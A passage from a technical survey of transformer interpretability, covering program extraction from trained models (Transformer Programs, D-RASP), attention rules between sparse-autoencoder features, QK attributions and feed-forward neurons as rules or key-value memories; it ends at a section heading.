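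The classes are harder to describe than the rule. One contains "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", but another contains "second", "told", "b", "did" and "spokesman". The program specifies exactly what the head copies, but a reader has to look through lists of words to understand the value variable.

### Later restricted designs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) presented a framework meant to address the limited expressivity and training difficulties of earlier interpretable designs. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presented the Discrete Transformer, whose residual stream holds numbers instead of categories. Its heads only move numbers between positions, and small feed-forward modules do the arithmetic, usually on two numbers at a time. As in Transformer Programs, training gradually turns soft choices into hard ones.

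The resulting heads do not translate directly into code, because each one compares queries and keys through a learned encoding of the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead test two hypotheses about a head's attention pattern. One is that the head attends a fixed number of steps back. The other is that it attends to the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. For the feed-forward modules, they use symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs. In the extracted program for adding the current and previous numbers, both heads attend one step back:

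```python
V1[1:] = V0[:-1]     # head 0
V2[1:] = V0[:-1]     # head 1
output = 1.00*V0 + 1.00*V1 + 0.01*V2
```

The second head is almost unused. In another task, the model had to output 1 if exactly one of the current and previous bits is 1. It again used two previous-token heads, together with a feed-forward module that multiplies the two bits. If $x$ is the current bit and $p$ is the previous one, the coefficients printed in the program combine to about $0.99x + 0.99p - 2xp$. The exact formula is $x + p - 2xp$.

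The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers. On the other four, accuracy was 99% for binary addition, 98% for bracket matching, 67% for a division task and 2% for simulating motion in a magnetic field. The method also worked on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rule their formula search could not express, so the success rate applies only to tasks that suited the method. Extraction is also less certain here than for Transformer Programs, because a line such as "head 0 attends one step back" is inferred from attention patterns, not translated from the weights. Some heads fit neither hypothesis, but Zhang and colleagues found that these heads did not influence the final programs.

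Zhang and colleagues' most useful experiment for understanding heads used the task of computing the larger of the last two numbers. Normally the model copied the previous number $p$ with one head, then used a feed-forward module to compute $p + \text{ReLU}(x - p)$, which is the larger of $p$ and the current number $x$. When they removed the feed-forward modules, a head learned to attend to the larger number directly. Both models give the same answers, but the first model's head chooses where to attend by position and the second's by the numbers themselves, so the task alone does not determine a head's rule.

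### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models in the usual way, without changing the architecture. They then translated each model into D-RASP, their dialect of RASP with real-valued selections. They prove that the translation is exact if the division in layer normalisation, which depends on the whole vector, can be replaced with multiplication by constants without changing the outputs.

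Under this condition, every residual-stream vector is a sum of named variables, each multiplied by its own matrix:

$$x_i = \sum_v v_i\, C_v$$

Before the first layer there are two variables. One marks the token, with the embedding matrix as its $C$, and the other marks the position, with the position embeddings as its $C$. A head with attention weights $a_{ij}$ turns each variable $v$ into a new one,

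$$v'_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad C_{v'} = C_v\, W_V W_O$$

For example, a previous-token head turns the token variable into a "previous token" variable that still has one entry per vocabulary item. Putting the sum into the score formula gives one term for each pair of variables:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{v,\,w} v_i\, \big(C_v\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, C_w^{\top}\big)\, w_j^{\top}$$

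In the first layer, these are the four parts of the score described earlier. In later layers, $v$ and $w$ also include variables that earlier heads computed. Each bracket is a table whose rows and columns stand for tokens or positions, so a person can read it. A feed-forward layer becomes a function of all earlier variables. Its output is at first an activation vector with no named entries.

The number of variables multiplies with each layer. In a model with four heads per layer, each head adds a copy of every variable, which gives five times as many. Splitting the feed-forward layer into one function per variable doubles that number. Two variables therefore become 20 after the first layer, 2,000 after the third and 20,000 after the fourth. Each head also needs one selection for every pair of variables it can read and another for every key variable alone. The fourth layer reads 2,000 variables,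 so it needs $4 \times (2{,}000^2 + 2{,}000)$ selections, or about 16 million lines of code.

### From 16 million lines to three

A model with one layer of four heads, trained to find the most frequent token in a string, translated into a program of 56 lines, while a model with four such layers, trained on the same task, translated into one of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues reduced both programs to the same three lines, which average the tokens with even attention, turn the average into logits, and apply the softmax. The most frequent token has the largest share of the average, so it gets the highest logit.

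To find out which lines matter, they put a trainable gate on each connection in the model. A closed gate replaces the information flowing through the connection with a trained constant. The training objective combines the difference between the pruned and original models' predictions with the number of open gates. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole components, then the individual variables that remain, and finally the pairs of query and key variables.

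The next step replaces what is left, where possible, with simple, named operations such as "k == q", the identity matrix, and "k == q-1", the identity matrix shifted by one. A replacement stays if it hardly changes how well the program matches the original model. If no named operation fits, Huang and colleagues push the table's entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read.

Decompilation was counted as successful if the program matched the model on at least 90% of inputs. A match required the same prediction at every output position, so a single different token in a long output counted as a mismatch for that input. The successful programs matched the model on 95% of inputs on average.

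This is a demanding measure of agreement in output, but some of the agreement may come from the procedure itself. The constants, and in some cases the feed-forward functions, are trained to reproduce the model's predictions, so they could compensate for parts that pruning wrongly removed. Still, because pruning starts from the model's actual weights, the result is better evidence about the mechanism than a program written from scratch to give the same outputs.

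One of the extracted programs copies a string in which every token is different. Leaving out the special treatment of start and end markers, it reads as follows:

```python
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)            # previous token
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)            # next token to output
logits = project(a2, op=(inp == out))
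prediction = softmax(logits + bias)
```

The first two lines are a previous-token head, although the procedure does not specifically search for one. If the string is "14 23 6 9" and the model has just output 23, the second selection finds the position whose previous token is 23 and copies the 6. Before named operations replaced the model's tables, most of the tables' large entries were already on the same diagonals, with some irregularities elsewhere, so "k == q-1" is a simplified version of what the model learned.

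### Which models have a short program

Huang and colleagues trained every model on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in models that also work on longer inputs, because earlier theory links short RASP programs to this ability. The table shows some of their models.

| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Accuracy up to 50 tokens (%) | Accuracy at 101–150 tokens (%) | Program found |
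|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, all tokens different | 2 | 1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | yes |
| Copy, all tokens different | 4 | 4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | no |
| Count from one number to another | 2 | 4 | 100.0 | 99.3 | yes |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | no |
| Most frequent token | 4 | 4 | 100.0 | 99.7 | yes |
| Sort | 1 | 1 | 97.8 | 100.0 | yes |
| Parity (odd or even number of ones) | 4 | 4 | 93.9 | 63.2 | no |
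| Binary addition | 4 | 2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | no |

On eight of the eleven tasks of this kind, at least one model worked on longer inputs, and decompilation succeeded for all eight. Decompilation failed for every model in this set that did not work on longer inputs. The two copying models give the clearest comparison because they are equally accurate on short inputs. One contains a previous-token head followed by an induction head, while the other apparently solves the short cases by a method that has no short description.

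The link is weaker in the other experiments. Huang and colleagues also used 17 formal languages, for which a model has to predict which symbols may come next. Fourteen models worked on longer inputs, but decompilation succeeded for only nine of them. It succeeded for nested brackets with a maximum depth of 2, 4 or 12 but failed for a depth of 3, because that model's layer normalisation could not be replaced with constants. The depth-3 model probably also implements something like a short program, since the models for the other three depths do, so a failed decompilation is weak evidence that a model has no simple algorithm.

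When training was repeated from ten random starts per task, having a program did not always coincide with working on longer inputs. For copying strings in which only pairs of neighbouring tokens are unique, all ten models worked on longer inputs, but only seven had a program. For finding the majority in three interleaved strings, none of the ten models reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, but two had a program.

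How Huang and colleagues measured success may also explain part of the failure on the other models. The program had to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including its errors on long ones. They tried again with inputs of up to 50 tokens for six models that were nearly perfect at that length. Three could then be simplified, but for the other three the match stayed near zero. So errors on longer inputs don't explain why the method fails on at least some models that are nearly perfect at their training lengths.

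Huang and colleagues do not claim that the method works on every model. They think models that fail on longer inputs rely on a tangle of heuristics, so there is no short program to find. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program because its training data are so varied, though it might contain small programs for particular tasks, as induction heads in real language models suggest. The method would also need changes to work on current language models, because it assumes absolute position embeddings and most of these models use RoPE.

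### Is a 300-line program an explanation?

A program can describe a model exactly and still be hard to understand. Friedman and colleagues examined a two-layer Transformer Program that sorts short lists with over 99% accuracy and takes about 300 lines of Python. One of its heads uses position as its query variable and token as its key variable. At positions 1 and 2 it looks for a 1 in the list, and at positions 3 to 6 it looks for a 4. If the list contains that number, the program becomes more likely to output it at that position. This is a sensible rule of thumb, since small numbers usually end up near the front of a sorted list, but it is not a sorting method. The rest of the program combines many such rules, so someone who reads all 300 lines may still be unable to say in general which lists it gets wrong.

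Friedman and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that a reader can trace how information moves between positions and use ordinary programming tools on the code. With a standard debugger, for example, they found a pair of heads in a sorting program that carries a token from an early position to later ones and from a late position to earlier ones. For complex tasks, they suggest reading a program as a collection of separate functions, each understandable by itself, instead of as one algorithm. They admit that the programs can be complicated and unintuitive.

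The reply is convincing for questions about a single prediction. If the entity recogniser labels a word as a location, a reader can check whether the word before it belonged to the class that includes "at" and "In". The reply is less convincing for questions about the whole model, such as whether it will sort every list correctly, because answering them requires knowing how the functions interact.

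Much of the programs' length also comes from the training method and the format. A person can write a sorting program for two layers with one head each, while the best learned program used three layers with eight heads each. Python code with one branch per query value gets longer as the number of values grows, even if all the branches follow the same pattern.

D-RASP programs look far shorter, but a single line can contain a whole table. In Huang and colleagues' sorting model, the table for 150 numbers has over 22,500 entries. That line is easy to understand because the table follows the simple pattern described earlier. Across all their programs, named operations replaced only 34% of selections, 30% of the steps that produce logits and 19% of feed-forward functions. A person has to interpret the rest. Huang and colleagues interpreted the sorting program's feed-forward step by comparing its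 inputs with its outputs on a dozen examples, and concluded that it picks out the largest entry.

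## Attention rules between learned features

Huang and colleagues traced every variable in small models back to tokens and positions. Doing this in a model the size of GPT-2 small would produce far too many variables, so for larger models researchers take their variables from a sparse autoencoder. Each learned feature is a variable whose value at a position is the feature's strength there. A matching rule relates features of the query to features of the key.

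### The score as a sum over feature pairs

An autoencoder writes the residual stream at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(i)\, r_m + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $f_m(i)$ is the strength of feature $m$ and $r_m$ is its direction. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Putting this sum into the formula for the attention score, once for the query and once for the key, gives

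$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\, A(m,n) + (\text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon), \qquad A(m,n) = \frac{r_m\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, r_n^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

$A(m,n)$ is the attention score for feature $m$ on the query side and feature $n$ on the key side. It depends only on the head's weights and the two features' directions, while the features' strengths depend on the text. If $m$ has strength 3 at the current position, $n$ has strength 2 at an earlier one, and $A(m,n)$ is 0.5, the pair adds $3 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score between these positions.

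The table of all these numbers is a graded matching rule, like a selector in D-RASP, but its rows and columns stand for features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) had already split scores this way, using features of the queries and keys themselves. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also writes out the terms with the constant $b$. As with the bias vectors in GPT-2, the terms that matter in a model without RoPE are those that pair $b$ with a key feature. They make the head favour positions with that feature, whatever the query is. The terms with $\varepsilon$ have no readable form, so the feature pairs explain less of the score when these terms are large.

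Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, also describe what the head writes. (Three of the four worked on Transformer Programs as well.) They train a second autoencoder on the head's output and ask which input features activate each output feature. Let $g$ be an output feature and $c$ the direction that its encoder reads. Without the constants, its strength at position $i$ is

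$$g_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \sum_n f_n(j)\, V(n)\Big), \qquad V(n) = r_n\, W_V\, c^{\top}$$

$V(n)$ is the value score of key feature $n$. Attending to a position with feature $n$ strengthens $g$ if $V(n)$ is positive and weakens it if $V(n)$ is negative.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

Depending on how the two scores combine, Friedman and colleagues distinguish three types of rule:

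- **Skip-gram rule**, written $[k] \ldots [q] \to g$: Key feature $k$ occurs somewhere earlier and query feature $q$ occurs now, so $g$ becomes stronger. This requires a high $A(q,k)$ and a positive $V(k)$.
- **Absence rule**, written $[k'] \ldots [q] \not\to g$: The head attends strongly to a distractor $k'$ with a low or negative value score, so $g$ becomes weaker.
- **Counting rule**: Whether $g$ is active depends on how often a key feature occurs, or on whether it occurs often enough to outweigh another.

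For example, a feature might promote "English" when a Canadian city occurs earlier and the current token is "speaks", though "Montreal" would suppress it. In practice, $g$ is a feature of the head's output, not a word, so these rules alone do not determine which token the model will predict.

Suppose that for the current query, key $k$ has an attention score of 4 and a value score of +1. A distractor $k'$ has an attention score of 6 and a value score of −0.5, and a neutral token has 0 for both. All features have strength 1, and each position holds only one of them. The output below is the sum before the ReLU:

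| Positions the head can read | Weight on $k$ | Weight on $k'$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| one $k$, one neutral | 0.98 | none | 0.98 |
| one $k$, one $k'$, one neutral | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.32 |
| three $k$, one $k'$, one neutral | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.07 |
| four $k$, one $k'$, one neutral | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Without $k'$, the skip-gram rule holds. A single $k'$ takes most of the attention, which makes the sum negative and switches $g$ off. Each $k'$ cancels $0.5\,e^{6-4} \approx 3.7$ occurrences of $k$, so the sum becomes positive again only when $k$ occurs at least four times. With two occurrences of $k'$, $k$ would have to occur at least eight times. The same scores produce all three types of rule, depending on the text.

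If the value score of $k'$ were zero, the output with one $k$ and one $k'$ would be 0.12, so $g$ would still be weakly active. A distractor can therefore suppress a feature just by drawing attention away from $k$.

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts where it is most active. In this example, all of those texts would contain $k$ and few would contain $k'$. A reader would probably infer the skip-gram rule but miss the absence rule, because a missing token is easy to overlook.

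### Rules for the heads of GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues trained one autoencoder with 2,048 features for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They followed the training setup of *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), except that they trained on each head separately instead of on all heads of a layer together. The input features came from existing autoencoders with 24,576 features each, which makes about 604 million possible feature pairs per head. They sampled 100 output features from each head and searched for rules in three steps:

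1. Take the 100 key features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of them, take the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which gives 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient. The gradient measures how much the output feature's strength would change if the pair's attention score were scaled up slightly, averaged over a small set of texts.

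Friedman and colleagues then used the highest-ranked pairs as skip-gram rules. They predicted that the output feature is active if, for at least one of these pairs, the query feature is active at the current token and the key feature is active at that token or an earlier one. They tested these predictions on texts where the output feature was most active and on an equal number of random texts where it was inactive.

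The paper concludes that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. Ranking the rules by gradient found more of the active cases when the lists were short, but also produced more false alarms. In higher layers, the rules generally fit worse and more of them were needed. One possible reason is that the input features are not the right units. A feature in a higher layer can also depend on tokens that earlier heads have copied to its position, so a rule written in terms of tokens needs three or more items.

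The test is fairly lenient. As Friedman and colleagues point out, random texts rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so a rule that is too broad may produce few false alarms. The test also ignores how strongly the feature is active. The descriptions of heads are also long. At 100 rules per feature, all the output features in the model would need about 29 million rules.

Some features are much simpler. One in the first layer is explained mostly by the rule that "If" appears earlier and the current token is " then". "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its attention score with " then" is 0.132. Another feature responds to text about cars and needs a longer list of rules, with keys such as " vehicle" and " truck" and queries such as " cruise" and " seat". The list is still easy to understand because its rules do not interact.

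### Features with a distractor

A third first-layer feature seems to mark the ends of web addresses. Its main rule has "://" as the key and "com" as the query, but the feature is inactive at the end of "http://twitter.com". The scores explain why:

| Key | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

Because "twitter" has a value score of almost zero, it probably suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". The label "the end of a web address" would be wrong for every address that contains "twitter", although it would be reasonable based on the most active examples.

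To estimate how common such cases are, Friedman and colleagues took the leading skip-gram rule of each feature and looked for a distractor, a key feature with a higher attention score for the same query and a negative value score. They report the result in several ways, which count different things:

| Share | What it counts |
|---|---|
| over a fourth | first-layer features with an absence rule |
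| over a third | features with a skip-gram rule that also have a distractor, apparently in the first layer |
| a majority | features with a skip-gram rule that also have a distractor, apparently across all layers |
| 5% to 25% | texts with both items of a skip-gram rule that also contain the distractor |

A breakdown by layer in the appendix shows that distractors become more common in higher layers, which would explain why the overall share is larger than the first-layer share. The leading rule is also chosen slightly differently in the appendix, by the product of the two scores instead of by the value score first.

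The first three figures come from the weights. A feature meets the condition fairly easily, because only one of the 24,576 candidates needs a higher attention score and a slightly negative value score. That candidate may never occur in the same text as the query, so the last figure is a better guide to how often absence rules matter in ordinary text.

Friedman and colleagues also tested the effect directly in the first layer. For each distractor, they found the token that activates it most and inserted one to four copies of it before texts that match the skip-gram rule. On average, the output feature became weaker with each added copy. Some of this decline would happen with any token, since every extra token takes some attention. In the worked example, four more neutral tokens would lower the output from 0.98 to 0.92. The output features were also weaker on average in natural texts that contained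 a distractor.

There is less evidence for counting rules. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples. A feature of head 10 in the first layer tends to be stronger when "games" occurs several times. A head can count this way without any distractor. If the start marker and each "games" have the same attention score, one "games" gets half the weight, two together get two thirds, and three together get three quarters.

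### Where the previous-token rule does not fit

The search for rules starts from key features with high value scores and then looks for queries that attend to them. It therefore assumes that the same key feature attracts attention and determines the output. A previous-token head violates this assumption because it attends by position but copies the token's identity or meaning.

Friedman and colleagues mention an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. The search would list adjective features, which would have high value scores, but omit position features, which would have value scores near zero even though they determine where the head attends. The second step would look for queries that attend to adjectives, but all the attention scores would be small, since the head attends to the previous token whether or not it is an adjective.

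The resulting rule would match roughly any token with an adjective somewhere before it. In "the old man saw the dog", this rule matches at "dog" because of "old", but the feature should be inactive there because the previous token is "the". The correct rule needs two key features at the same position, one marking the position as one step back and one marking the token as an adjective. Friedman and colleagues leave rules of this kind to future work.

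Even if the search included position features, the rule would be long. Some of GPT-2's input features stand for single positions, so "one step back" would become a list of separate pairs (69 attends to 68, 81 attends to 80, and so on), much like the list of cases in the Transformer Program. RoPE models don't have such features in the residual stream, so feature pairs would explain very little about where their previous-token heads attend.

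Position can also matter in rules that are mainly about meaning. "Then" might attend less to an "If" that is much further back, which a single skip-gram rule cannot express.

### QK attributions

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the same sum to explain single prompts. For a chosen head and pair of positions, they multiply each feature pair's attention score by the strengths of the two features, then sort the resulting terms, which they call QK attributions, by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to a link between two features, to find which heads are worth examining.

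The first example is a case of induction in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Some heads move information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Other heads later attend from the second "Aunt" to that "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it now carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle.

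The heads in the first step act like previous-token heads, but the largest terms in their attention scores pair "first name" features in the query with "title before a name" features in the key. They may therefore follow the rule "from a name to its title" instead of "one step back". Both rules lead to the same position in the example sentence. Kamath and colleagues left position out of the analysis and suggest that position probably matters when a text contains several names with titles.

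To test the second step, they weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for an aunt. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough to get this result, so the other heads apparently compensate for some of the change.

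A single attention score can also combine several matching rules. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for "token after Mary". Separately, the query feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" matches the same feature in the key. Pairing one rule's query feature with the other's key feature adds little, so the two rules contribute to the score mostly independently.

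Feature pairs can also express rules that are hard to state in terms of tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes an induction head for rhymes. In a poem, it attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head follows the induction rule but matches sounds instead of tokens. Its OV circuit copies the line break, as in an ordinary induction head.

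QK attributions explain an attention score, but not how positions compete in the softmax. A position may get most of the weight because its own score is high or because something lowers the other scores. The second case would correspond to an absence rule. The terms for the other positions are available, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important ones. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question, the autoencoders' reconstruction errors also hid part of the computation.

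A list of terms for one prompt also doesn't show how far a rule extends. Luger and colleagues examined a head that joins the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. The attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, which suggests a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit.

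### Singular vectors as query and key directions

One can also look for the directions that a head compares without training an autoencoder. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts, each with one direction for the query and one for the key. For the QK circuit, this gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{d_h} \sigma_\ell\, (x_i \cdot u_\ell)\,(x_j \cdot v_\ell)$$

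Each term multiplies the query position's component along $u_\ell$ by the key position's component along $v_\ell$ and weights the product by $\sigma_\ell$. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such terms, compared with 604 million feature pairs. However, singular vectors are always orthogonal to each other, and there is no obvious reason why a model's features should be.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studied a small model that learns its features and an attention head together. In the simplest case, the head had to attend when one feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the QK circuit had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along these two features. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, and all 40 features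 in those pairs lined up with singular vectors. These features had also become orthogonal to each other, probably because this made them easier to reconstruct.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested the prediction that, if singular vectors line up with features, a few terms of the sum should account for why a head attends more to one position than to the others. They examined the heads that Pythia-160M uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. One to four terms were typically enough to reach the difference between the attended position's score and the average of the others. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the sum was no longer concentrated in a few terms.

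This count can make the result look simpler than it is, because terms can be negative. If the terms were 6, 3, 2 and −6, the first alone would reach the total of 5, even though the other three are not small. The toy experiments also mostly covered heads with fewer relevant features than dimensions, whereas a same-token head has far more features than dimensions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) names heads that detect identical tokens as an exception to the idea that heads test for a few low-dimensional features.

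In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use these directions to trace a whole prompt with a method called ACC++. ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and projects each output onto each singular vector. In layer 5 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, this gives over 4,000 candidate signals on the query side alone. ACC++ ranks them by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals explain why the head attended there, and ACC++ then repeats the procedure on the heads that wrote them.

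Because ACC++ measures the effect on the weight after the softmax, it takes the competition between positions into account. The earlier version, ACC, from Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, used a linear approximation and kept many more components and connections. The table gives averages for the task with names:

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
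|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For the last column, a language model wrote a short description of each signal from the contexts where it was strongest. A signal counted as interpretable if a language model judge accepted the description significantly more often for such contexts than for random ones. This is a low bar, but more than two thirds of the signals in Gemma, the largest of the three models, did not meet it. So ACC++ can identify which direction made a head attend even when no one can say what that direction represents.

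The circuits also vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, they depend heavily on the order of the names, and the same heads receive different signals in different groups of prompts. A rule inferred from one prompt may therefore not hold for another prompt of the same task.

Another approach starts from a variable that the researcher has chosen. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, pair each query $q$ with two keys, one that matches it on this variable ($k^+$) and one that doesn't ($k^-$), while keeping everything else the same. They then compute

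$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top} k^{+}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top} k^{-}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions that carry the variable in the queries and in the keys. In toy heads with two known variables, exchanging these parts of two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other.

The method recovered the number of dimensions of each variable only when the head had room for both variables. Otherwise, the head mixed them. Even with enough room, the head processed each independent coordinate of a variable separately. A researcher can therefore find the right subspace for a variable that the model does not process as a single unit.

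### Training a model to attend less

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change a trained model to make it easier to explain. They add an on-off gate for each pair of positions and continue training. Each gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A closed gate sets the attention weight for its pair to zero. The training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to that of the original model.

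In GPT-2, 0.22% of the gates stayed open, fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Since the weights no longer have to add up to one, a head can attend to nothing. The large share of attention that GPT-2's later layers normally give to the start marker almost disappeared.

A model with fewer open gates also has fewer components to explain. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 to account for 90% of its preference for the right answer when copying a string of letters, but only 9 in the sparse version. They also studied how features for "large" raise the logit of "small" in the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five query–key pairs accounted for 80% of this effect, each in a different head and all from "large" to the last position.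 The original model needed more than 40 heads.

Draye and colleagues then asked which features made these five heads attend to "large". They found mainly features for "large" and "opposite" on the key side, and features for text inside quotation marks on the query side. The rule is roughly "attend from a quotation to a word whose opposite is needed". Kamath and colleagues found a somewhat different rule for a similar French prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for "opposite" were important on the query side.

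These explanations apply to the sparse model, and the original may work differently. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads for two tasks in the two versions of GPT-2, 40% to 50% were the same. Of the open connections in the sparse model, only 5% to 10% were among the strongest in the corresponding head of the original, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Their aim was to replace complicated circuits with simpler ones, so they do not regard this as a failure. But a rule from the sparse model is only a hypothesis about the original until someone tests it there.

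## Feed-forward layers as rules and lookup tables over token patterns

After a previous-token head has run, the residual stream at "York" in "New York" holds "York" as the current token and "New" as the previous token. A neuron in the feed-forward layer can read both, so it can respond to the pair.

A feed-forward neuron that reads both "keep" and "in" can promote "mind" without promoting "bay". Such neurons can therefore avoid the "keep … in bay" errors that one-layer models without feed-forward layers make.

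### A neuron for "New York"

Let $p$ be 1 if the previous token is "New" and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be 1 if the current token is "York" and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a neuron's input vector has the dot product $p + c$ with the residual stream, and that the neuron has a constant bias of −1. Its activation is then

$$h = \text{ReLU}(p + c - 1)$$

| Previous token is "New" | Current token is "York" | $p + c - 1$ | Activation |
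|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −1 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is active only when "York" follows "New". If its output vector raises the logit of "City", the neuron implements the rule "previous token 'New', current token 'York', so promote 'City'".

The bias determines how many conditions have to hold. With a bias of 0, either word would activate the neuron, and both together would activate it twice as strongly. Requiring three conditions would take a bias of −2.

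The ReLU is essential. Without it, the four rows would give −1, 0, 0 and 1, so "New" would add 1 whatever the current token was, and "York" would add 1 whatever came before it. The amount of activation due to the pair itself, rather than to either token alone, is $h(1,1) - h(1,0) - h(0,1) + h(0,0)$, which is 1 with the ReLU and 0 without it.

### Partial matches

In a trained model, $p$ and $c$ are rarely exactly 0 or 1. The previous-token head may put only 90% of its weight on "New", and the directions for different tokens overlap. The table below shows what happens if "Old" has an overlap of 0.3 with "New", and "Yorkshire" has an overlap of 0.6 with "York". The last column is for a stricter neuron with a bias of −1.5 and twice the output weight, so both neurons give 1 for a perfect match.

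| Text | $p$ | $c$ | $\text{ReLU}(p+c-1)$ | $2\,\text{ReLU}(p+c-1.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New York", copied perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "New York", 90% of the weight on "New" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "New Yorkshire" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Old York" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The stricter neuron does not activate on "Old York", but it is more sensitive to imperfect copying. Small overlaps can also add up. If ten unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.05 with the first neuron's input vector, they contribute 0.5 in total and make the neuron half active at "York" even without "New".

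Such a leak does not necessarily affect the prediction. Another neuron may respond to "Old York" and write the opposite vector, so the rule for one neuron does not determine what the whole layer does.

### Rules, lookup tables and key–value memories

A rule consists of a short condition and one effect. It does not specify what happens when the condition fails, and several rules can apply to the same input.

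A lookup table lists every possible input with its output, so exactly one row applies to each input. A table over pairs of tokens has separate rows for "New York", "Old York", and "York New", even though people rarely write the last one.

A key–value memory is a set of pattern vectors (the keys), each with an output vector (its value). It compares the input with all the keys and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes feed-forward layers this way, with each neuron's input vector as a key and its output vector as the value. Earlier work on neural memories used the same formula, but with a softmax in place of the ReLU. An attention head also matches keys and adds up values, but it computes them from the text at other positions, while a feed-forward layer's keys and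 values are fixed weights. Without a softmax, the neurons in a feed-forward layer also don't reduce each other's activations, so any number of them can be fully active at once.

The three descriptions differ on "Old York." The rule for "New York" does not apply to it. A lookup table has a separate row for it, which may contain anything. A key–value memory gives it a share of the output of every pattern it resembles.

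### What 160 neurons respond to

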